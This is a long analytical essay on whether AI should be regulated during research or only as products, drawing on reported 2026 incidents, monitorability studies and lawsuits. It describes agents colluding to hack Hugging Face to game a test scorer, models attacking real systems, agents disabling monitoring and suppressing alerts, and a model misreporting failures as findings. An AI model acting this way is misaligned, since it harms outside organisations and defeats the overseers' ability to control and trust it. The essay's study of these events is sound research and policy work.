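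The argument depends on a fairly definite point after which mistakes become irrecoverable. If AI improves gradually and people keep several ways of stopping it, developers might get many warnings from systems that try to escape control and fail. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that a sufficiently capable system would have reason to behave well until it expected to succeed, so gradual progress would produce fewer useful warnings. This reply is plausible only for a system that has the goal of escaping control and can hide it, so it matters a great deal whether developers can detect hidden intentions.

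By the same reasoning, MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argues that if there is "a decent chance" that superintelligence would cause human extinction, developers should wait until they know how to build it safely. Waiting would deprive people of whatever benefits the technology might have brought. That loss is easier to accept if the risk of extinction is 10% than if it is one in a billion, so people who disagree about the probability will tend to disagree about the policy.

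### Why the loop might hold

MIRI was responding to OpenAI, which defends a version of iterative engineering that it calls iterative deployment. The company releases increasingly capable systems, studies how people use and misuse them, and applies what it learns to the next release. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes safety as a science that depends on this experience as well as on theory. OpenAI considers the step-by-step increase in models' usefulness an advantage because it has given society time to adapt. It expects the path to human-level AI to be continuous.

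Releasing a system exposes it to far more situations than a laboratory can test, but it also exposes the public to faults the laboratory missed, so a developer still has to decide how much evidence of safety it needs beforehand. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, thought the company's statement put the burden of proof in the wrong place. He was concerned that it favoured releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). He did not reject iterative deployment, and pointed out that OpenAI's cautious release of GPT-2 in stages had been an example of it.

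A developer can also find and fix failures without involving the public. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a limited number of staff used a model trained for long tasks. The model's persistence helped it solve hard problems but also gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access. It then used these failures to build new tests and improve the model's training.

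This is a good example of iterative engineering, since people saw the failures, survived them and learned from them. But it happened during internal use, when there was no product on the market. It also worked because OpenAI was willing to stop, which at that stage was the company's own decision. A rule requiring developers to pause in such circumstances would support iterative engineering, but it would also regulate research and development.

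Iterative engineering also requires repairs to keep up with failures. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reported that the pace of development and the rising cost of computing power were making it difficult for researchers to evaluate frontier models, whose abilities were also becoming harder to measure. Investigators could take apart a Comet airliner while the rest of the fleet was grounded, but AI evaluators may still be studying one model when its successor arrives, and their findings may not apply to the new model.

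Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for confidence in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades. In their view, a new AI ability has little effect until companies build useful products from it and organisations change how they work. Adoption is slowest where mistakes could hurt people, such as in hospitals, which gives engineers and regulators time to find problems.

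Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world. People decide how much power to give an AI system. A company would be unlikely to put software in charge of a factory if that software had misunderstood simple instructions in an office. Dangerous misunderstandings should therefore appear in minor tasks first. They regard deception by AI systems as an important engineering problem, which developers should look for before and after release. They would rather make society resilient to many kinds of failure than restrict AI based on uncertain predictions.

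Driverless cars fit their account well. In October 2023 a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. Cruise's rival Waymo, which had a better safety record, expanded. The failure was visible, and officials could stop the cars without stopping all driverless research. However, California required permits to test driverless cars on public roads and to offer rides in them, so this success too involved rules that applied before sale.

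Their argument is strongest for AI in ordinary businesses, where a manager must choose to adopt it and can withdraw it. It is weaker for frontier developers, which adopt their own models very quickly and may give them considerable freedom during internal use. An agent can also gain power that nobody chose to give it, however slowly hospitals adopt AI. OpenAI's agents did so in July 2026, when they broke out of their test environment.

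### Can people still see the failures?

Much of the disagreement is about whether developers will be able to notice when an AI system behaves badly. They usually rely on a monitor, often another language model, to review an agent's actions. The monitor may also read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes down as it works. If an agent writes that it intends to delete a file to hide a mistake, the monitor can block the action.

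The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests how well AI systems can be monitored. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers need to be able to track what their systems do and investigate afterwards, because they cannot yet guarantee that the systems will behave as intended.

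AISI's researchers gave models mathematics problems to solve without writing any working. The best recent model solved problems that would take a strong student several times as long as the problems earlier models could solve. In a second experiment, the researchers told models to leave particular things out of their written reasoning, and recent models were better at this. In a third, they told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. Recent models escaped unnoticed more often, at least from the weakest sandboxes.

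These experiments measured what models can do when instructed, not how often they hide their reasoning in ordinary use. 凤凰网 notes that AISI gave no figure for the latter. Models still had difficulty controlling what they wrote over very long stretches of reasoning, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI concluded that monitoring was still useful, but saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

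OpenAI's research suggests why the trend might continue. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, by Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), examined models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning and to control what that reasoning contains. Either ability could make the reasoning less informative. Models that were better at predicting text after pre-training were also better at solving problems without written reasoning. Some changes to a model's internal structure also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models could increase a model's control over its written reasoning. The researchers called these abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but they expected more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

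The comparison with aircraft is imperfect because improvements that make an AI model more useful can also make its faults harder to see, whereas a better jet engine is not usually harder to inspect. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) raised the possibility that a model could become harder to monitor and yet misbehave less. But developers need good monitoring to know whether the model is misbehaving less.

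Researchers in a field called interpretability are therefore trying to understand what happens inside models. A model represents information as long lists of numbers, called activations, which people cannot read directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, presented a method for translating activations into English. One language model turns the activations into a written description, and a second tries to reconstruct them from the description alone. The researchers train the two models together and give a greater reward for a closer reconstruction. A description that leaves out important information should make accurate reconstruction harder.

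Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the researchers supported these findings with other methods. This is the kind of hidden fact that Wentworth feared developers would miss. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward truthful explanations, so a fluent description could still be wrong and is weaker evidence than a crack an engineer finds in a fuselage.

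In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team said it was now concentrating on work that could improve safety within about 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team had long tried to understand models completely by breaking them down into parts and describing how the parts worked together, but this had proved difficult. It now wants to detect bad behaviour that a model does not mention in its reasoning, and to find out why models misbehaved in past incidents. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier (Nanda, Engels and colleagues 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

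Neither team has given up on understanding models, and partial understanding can be enough for a repair. The Farnborough investigators found the Comet's weak point without a complete theory of metals. Anthropic already runs monitors on models in use that are built on tools for translating activations into text. But Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence. Until they are, developers will still depend heavily on what models do and write, which AISI found was becoming less revealing.

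In an informal post, Jordan Taylor, who led the AISI research, wrote that he thought present oversight was fairly good, since people can usually catch AI systems that deliberately do something wrong. But he suspected that researchers might be "playing on easy-mode today", because more capable systems will be better at evading oversight and will do work that is harder for people to follow.

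## What do the AI agent incidents of 2026 show about the two approaches?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers, and the company took more than a week to notice. Their main target was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. This and several other incidents in 2026 test both parts of Yann LeCun's position. If AI does harm mainly through products, it should do little serious harm before release. If engineers can make AI safe by correcting failures, they should be able to find out what went wrong and stop it from happening again.

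### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company did not intend to release was mainly responsible for the incident. It had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's products because the tests were meant to measure what it could do. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for only about 5% of the activity.

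OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. On 8 July, an agent stuck on its task left a request for help where other agents could find it. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

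The agents were apparently trying to cheat on the tests. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Within hours, the agents found a way to produce the right answers without doing the work, but they expected the automated scorer to check their methods. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check methods.

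METR found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. One wrote that it was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on. The agents joined because they thought the attack would help the group's research and because they tended to help their peers. Once it began, more than 90% of the agents active on the message board quickly took part.

The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face and credentials for its messaging system. They also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and gained control of part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI said its customers' data was unaffected.

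Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before a security alert led OpenAI to investigate. One of OpenAI's teams had seen earlier signs in late May, when agents left messages and reached the internet, but the people who handled an outage in early July did not understand their significance. They repaired the affected system and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents were online again.

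### Other incidents in 2026

Nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in records its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

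In all four cases, a model working alone had been told that it had no internet access, but an error in an outside partner's test environment had left it connected.

| Incident | Stage | Who was harmed | Existing law |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents | Internal evaluation | Hugging Face, a customer of Modal, OpenAI itself | California's unfair competition and nuisance law, on which the state has sued |
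| Claude Mythos 5 | Evaluation | Owners of 15 systems that installed its malicious software; a security company whose database it entered | General law, such as negligence |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Evaluation | A company with the same name as the fictional target, which lost user data and records | General law |
| Anthropic's research model | Evaluation | Outsiders whose accounts it entered | General law |
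| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Evaluation | Outside organisations | General law |

All five incidents happened during evaluations, not while a customer was using a product. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a sixth, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet while the UK's AI Security Institute was testing it. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

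Internal use of AI has also caused problems. OpenAI describes a model that openly told an employee it was working around a security scanner. In October the company disclosed that agents used internally had been able to suppress safety alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

These incidents are strong evidence that AI can harm outsiders before it is sold, but they do not show that research is generally more dangerous than products. In cybersecurity tests, testers tell models to attack targets, usually without the safeguards that customers' versions have. Anthropic found that the safeguards on one of its released models, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it examined in detail. Developers have also searched their test records especially carefully. Families in the chatbot cases blame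 released products for deaths, a much graver harm than any Hugging Face suffered.

Product law did not cover the tests, and rules for frontier AI covered them only partly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with Californian and EU law, applies to models it has released, and to internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model evading oversight. OpenAI also had a binding agreement with California from its 2025 corporate restructuring, which would not bind other developers. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the agreement required security commitments and an internal committee to review each model's safety.

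Officials have sometimes described the episode in the language of product law. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a statement by the Pennsylvania Attorney General on behalf of a coalition of 15 states, says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. OpenAI says that the model escaped from a test and that the company never meant to release it.

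### Bad sandboxes or bad behaviour?

LeCun thinks the incidents were failures of ordinary security. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He also said that many AI laboratories lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity.

He is right that better containment would have prevented much of the harm. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have occurred if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. But while Anthropic's agents already had internet access, OpenAI's agents found and combined several previously unknown flaws to escape a sandbox that would have held a weaker model. They also went beyond OpenAI's instructions, which were to attack test programs, not Hugging Face.

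Anthropic's first explanation was close to LeCun's. In July it said its incidents were more like operational failures than misbehaviour, because the models had written that they believed the internet was simulated. It withdrew this explanation in September, after its researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and changed the evidence available to the model. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous.

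The researchers also showed individual pieces of the evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the history of the task. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a biased way that allowed it to continue. Anthropic found no attempt by the model to conceal anything and no goal beyond finishing the exercise.

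Opus 4.7, by contrast, correctly identified its target as a real company but treated the exercise as permission to attack. When researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, it attacked much less often. Clearer instructions might have prevented that incident, whereas Mythos 5 needed a better sandbox or better training.

Even if LeCun's explanation were completely correct, it would not support leaving research unregulated. If good sandboxes would have protected Hugging Face, a rule requiring developers to use them would have too. Product regulation could not have protected the company, because there was no product. LeCun could reply that such incidents are costly and embarrassing enough to make developers improve their sandboxes voluntarily.

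In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) is more worried about what the same behaviour would do in a stronger system. He concedes that nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and that the economic damage was minimal, but argues that a group of more capable agents with a similar level of misalignment, meaning a similar tendency to act against people's intentions, could have caused a catastrophe. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over computers across the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also rejects the idea that this was one company's failure, since Anthropic and others have had similar, though less severe, incidents.

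The 6-to-12-month forecast is Amodei's own judgement, and his argument assumes that models' behaviour will not improve much as they become more capable. Anthropic's tests provide some evidence that it is improving. In a simulated version of one of the exercises, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30% of the time, but only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to know how they would act in reality.

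If the improvement is real, the rate of harmful actions has fallen by a factor of about 2.7. But if a more capable model did three times as much damage each time it misbehaved, the expected damage would still be slightly higher than before. The incidents alone are not enough to tell whether engineers can reduce misbehaviour faster than its consequences grow. LeCun would presumably expect them to, while Amodei is not confident that they can at the present pace.

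OpenAI and Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, called the Hugging Face attack a warning shot. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, added that it might be the last one people get.

### What OpenAI repaired

After the attack, OpenAI locked away the research model's weights, paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release, and expanded its monitoring. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the new system is designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the training run or test. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the monitoring adds about a fifth to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI's largest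 training run was still paused when the company announced these changes in August.

The August repairs did not prevent another research model from gaining limited access to the internet in September. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, then banned all live internet access during frontier training.

OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists the flaws they found, including ways to escape from reinforced virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between supposedly isolated tasks. It is much better to find such flaws in a deliberate test than to learn of them from a company that the agents have already attacked.

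By November, OpenAI had a system that automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also order a halt, which stops the model's output within 35 seconds, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

The 35 seconds begin when somebody gives the order, so the halt's usefulness depends on the monitoring that prompts it. In July, OpenAI's security alert came nine days after the agents discovered working Hugging Face credentials. If the new monitoring had recognised the problem at once and met its targets, OpenAI could have stopped the agents in about an hour. The message board took a few hours to attract its first 50 agents, so stopping them that quickly would probably have prevented the attack.

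OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. It is also working towards safety cases for training, which it proposes should cover technical safeguards, operating procedures and investigations of past incidents. It describes a full safety case as an aspiration, so the documents may fall short of proving that a training run is safe.

This is iterative engineering, and parts of it are working. People survived the failures, found many of the causes and used them to design stronger barriers. But iterative engineering also requires people to notice failures and repair them before many more occur, and OpenAI has done this less well. Its staff missed the signs in May, its July repair lasted about three days, and another model got online roughly a month after the company announced the August repairs.

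Cutting off a model's internet access protects outsiders during training but does not change what the model would do with access, and many customers want agents that can use the internet. OpenAI has increased its training against misbehaviour, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in August that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

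Monitoring also has weaknesses. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents. But another kind of monitor, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to the same false conclusion, that the internet was simulated.

Outsiders could check only part of OpenAI's account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and the later break-in to its own network. METR says the investigation also did not cover how well the safeguards worked, how much damage was done or the planned repairs. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR said nothing important to its conclusions was missing apart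 from what it noted. METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader and gives METR at least eight weeks, with access to employees and to records from outside the dates of the incidents.

The pauses were also voluntary, so LeCun could cite them as evidence that companies act responsibly without rules on research. But OpenAI paused only after its agents had attacked an outsider, and Anthropic said in August that its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary. OpenAI now wants Congress to pass mandatory safety rules based on what models can do.

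### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta considers the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security. No court has tested his allegations yet.

American hacking law mainly punishes people who knowingly or intentionally enter a computer without permission, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the attack. Bonta therefore relies on two older and more general parts of Californian law.

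One is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it had strong safeguards while it used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. The other is the law of public nuisance, which covers activities that unreasonably interfere with rights the whole public shares, such as the right to use a road. Bonta argues that OpenAI's practices endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public.

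*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it refused to give investigators the details. "Losing control" here evidently includes incidents that OpenAI could stop, so it is broader than loss of control in the strict sense. OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It cited its technical report, the independent investigation and its new safeguards as evidence of its openness.

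Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits from the risky ones, repay money that people and organisations lost, and pay $2,500 per violation. If each of the 80 alleged losses of control counted as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000, although a court might count them differently. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could therefore matter much more than the penalties.

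The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* explains that Florida, which sued in June, treats ChatGPT as a defective product. California's nuisance claim, by contrast, does not need a product, so it could apply to a laboratory that had never sold anything. The deception claim is narrower because it depends on what the company told the public, so a developer that promised nothing would be harder to sue.

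Bonta still has to persuade the court that an attack on one company threatened the public at large. OpenAI may not be able to argue that its agents acted on their own, because AB 316 rules out that defence in California. If Bonta wins, developers in California will have a strong reason to contain their models during testing. But judges would work out case by case what good containment requires, usually after a model had escaped.

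## Is it too early to make rules for systems that do not exist yet?

LeCun's critics want rules for existing systems, such as the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and also for more capable systems that nobody has built. One common objection is that rules for systems that don't exist yet are premature, because legislators would be guessing what to regulate. Another is that worrying about future catastrophes distracts people from the harm AI does now.

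### The Collingridge dilemma

LeCun's question about making turbojets safe in 1930 is an example of what scholars call the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in 1980. Early in a technology's development, people can control it but do not yet know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, control has become slow and expensive (Chesterman, 2023).

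*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains both parts of the dilemma. A new technology is still changing, and its effects become clear only after companies have turned it into products and people have adjusted their lives to it. By then, many people have an interest in keeping it.

Collingridge's example was the car. In the 1900s a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. It could do something about dust, but it could not have predicted what cars would do to cities. By the time those effects were obvious, millions of people depended on driving.

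Early rules for AI could easily have had the wrong target. Technology Liberation Front (2018), a blog sceptical of such rules, quotes a writer who urged governments in 2014 to regulate AI "early and often". Chatbots like ChatGPT were still years away, and even LeCun did not foresee them. He was working on video at the time, and says in LeCun and Manyika that he was surprised when a simple form of prediction worked so well for text. In April 2021, the European Commission proposed an AI Act without rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them later, largely after ChatGPT appeared.

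But waiting may be more dangerous with AI than it was with cars. Shen (2026) argues that AI makes the dilemma worse because it develops rapidly, is hard to see inside and spreads across many sectors. Open-weight models are an extreme case because nobody can recall the weights once they are published, whereas a city can still rebuild its roads at great expense.

Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they could reverse, and to keep a technology correctable even after it was in wide use. He did not see better predictions as the solution. His advice favours early rules that a government can easily drop if they prove useless, such as a duty to report incidents. A licensing system is harder to abolish, because officials and established companies may come to depend on it. His advice also counts against waiting if a developer could meanwhile do something irreversible, such as publish a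 dangerous model. Chesterman thinks the real question is when to regulate an emerging technology, rather than whether to.

### Why Amodei changed his mind about slowing down

Dario Amodei thinks it was too early to slow AI development in 2023 but that it no longer is. In September 2026 he wrote that the idea "made little sense" when people first proposed it, because developers would not have known what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

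This is a big concession to LeCun, who said in 2023 that it was premature to discuss the safety of human-level AI before anyone had a plausible blueprint for it. Amodei now calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

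Two developments convinced Amodei that the matter had also become urgent. One was the attack on Hugging Face. The other was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems were increasingly able to help build their successors. He fears that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems.

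His concession is about slowing development, not about regulation, which he had already asked the Senate for in July 2023. The concession also leaves out a benefit of extra time that does not depend on how capable the models are. The AI Act's first high-risk rules will apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed the Act. A slowdown in 2023 would have given legislators and independent evaluators time to prepare, even if researchers had learned little from the models.

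### How limited are today's systems?

LeCun's case for waiting depends partly on how limited AI is. In 2023 he said that AI systems "can't really plan at all". In LeCun and Manyika, published in early 2026, he argued that an intelligent system solves an unfamiliar problem by searching through possible solutions and checking whether each one works, and that a pure LLM does not search. Some newer systems generate many answers and choose the best, which LeCun considers a very primitive kind of search. He also said that developers can train an LLM on common questions but not on the endless variety of unusual ones, so an unusual question may get a nonsensical answer.

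He still expects machines to match people eventually, after several conceptual breakthroughs, but thinks that for a long time scientists will use AI like a staff of diligent research assistants.

The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are hard to reconcile with some of this. On 6 October, OpenAI released AI-written work on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. The computer program Lean had checked complete proofs for 42% of the 372 problems. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems that mathematicians had failed to solve, and its model fully solved roughly 6% of them. Each result took the equivalent of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use.

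On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) points out that the big news in mid-2025 was that AI could match the best high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

These results count against LeCun's claim that LLMs fail when a question is too far from their training, because nobody can train a model on the solution to an unsolved problem. In defense of his 2026 position, he can fairly reply that he had already made an exception for mathematics.

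The models did use existing ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer says a technique he had used in his own work appeared in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two completely different problems. He adds that human mathematicians are also said to have only a few tricks, which they use again and again.

Solving mathematical problems is not dangerous in itself. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical uses for the October results, although he expected some to follow once people understood the new ideas (Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*). Whether AI can do AI research matters more for the speed of future progress.

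Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested one part of that work: choosing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. They gave 20 models eight research problems, such as selecting training data and making models resist malicious prompts. Each model described the experiments it wanted, and the same separate AI agent always wrote and ran the code. Every attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on one advanced chip. They also recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each problem.

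Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as these experts (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37), so it would need about 10 hours of computing to reach a score that would take them 23. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

The findings are less clear about the speed of progress. The efficiency of the best models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months after that, which would be a 16-fold increase in a year. But the quality of their final results doubled every 14.6 months throughout, an increase of about 77% a year.

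The two measures can differ this much because research usually has diminishing returns. Suppose an expert gains 10 points every time the hours of computing double, and reaches 100 points after 40 hours. A model that is always 20 points ahead will reach 100 points after only 10 hours, so it is four times as efficient. But after 40 hours its score is 120, only 20% better than the expert's. Amodei could cite the efficiency trend as evidence that progress is accelerating, while LeCun could cite the final results as evidence that it is gradual.

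Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions. They found no component that was new to the research literature in those submissions or in the experts', so originality did not separate people from AI on these problems. The problems came with a quick, reliable way to score each attempt, and the test did not measure whether a model could choose a problem worth solving.

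Most real work has no such score. In November, Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two models at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) had found much the same a month earlier with slightly older models. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it limited the length of responses so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. In general, the AI systems were better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement. But Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because an AI model could usually do it at the first attempt.

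Ethan Mollick calls this combination of strengths and weaknesses "jagged". In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he judges that Claude Fable 5.2 is almost as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but still well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

LeCun's 2023 description of AI is therefore out of date, although he is still right that AI lacks some abilities that people have. Those gaps are not very reassuring because a system can be dangerous without being good at everything. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, three months before Epoch found that newer models still could not do its staff's work.

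Nobody yet knows whether AI's rapid progress on problems with clear scores will extend to choosing problems and judging results. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their efficiency trend into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They called this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast.

The objection that rules are premature is stronger against some rules than others. Legislators cannot sensibly specify how a safe superintelligence should work internally, because nobody knows how to build one. They know much more about what can go wrong when a developer tests a capable agent without isolating it properly, and stronger agents will need isolation too.

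### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harm?

In May 2023 many leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. AI ethics researchers objected that this was the wrong priority. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender wrote in *Scientific American* that AI was already causing real harm, including wrongful arrests and fake pornography, and that people should focus on this instead of "end-of-humanity hype". An editorial in *Nature* made a similar argument in June. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial's claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

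These critics made two claims. The first is that attention is limited, so paying attention to a speculative catastrophe leaves less for the people AI is harming now. The second is that stories about all-powerful AI help technology companies by making their products seem more impressive and their executives seem like the natural people to advise governments.

Both claims support regulating products, as LeCun wants, but not leaving development unregulated. AI ethics researchers have long criticised how companies collect training data and treat the workers who label it, and both happen before there is a product to sell.

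*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim about attention in three survey experiments with 10,800 people. The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June. They published their hypotheses before each experiment, which made it harder to pick convenient results afterwards.

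They assigned participants to four groups. One group read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and the last read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms and, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious those harms would be.

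The headlines about catastrophe made people somewhat more inclined to think AI could cause one. On a five-point scale, ratings rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent drop in ratings for immediate harms, which should have fallen if the distraction argument were right. In all groups, people considered AI more capable of causing immediate harm than a catastrophe, and thought immediate harm more likely.

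One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance after a correction for the large number of hypotheses. In the third, larger experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction.

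This is good evidence that reading about one danger does not immediately make people forget another. Gilardi concluded that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'", according to the University of Zurich. But participants could give both dangers a high rating without giving anything up, whereas a legislature that spends a month on one bill has less time for others. The experiments measured reactions to five headlines, not the effects of years of news coverage, and they did not test whether talk of catastrophe gives companies more influence.

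Researchers would need to examine hearings, budgets and staff to find out whether lawmakers are distracted. In 2025 California passed both a law on catastrophic risks from frontier models and a law on chatbots that might encourage suicide, so a legislature can do both. The European Union, however, began applying its duties for general-purpose models in August 2025 but postponed its rules on hiring and credit. There is no good evidence that work on general-purpose models caused the delay. Still, both kinds of rule need people who understand AI, and governments have few of them.

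### Rules that wait for a trigger

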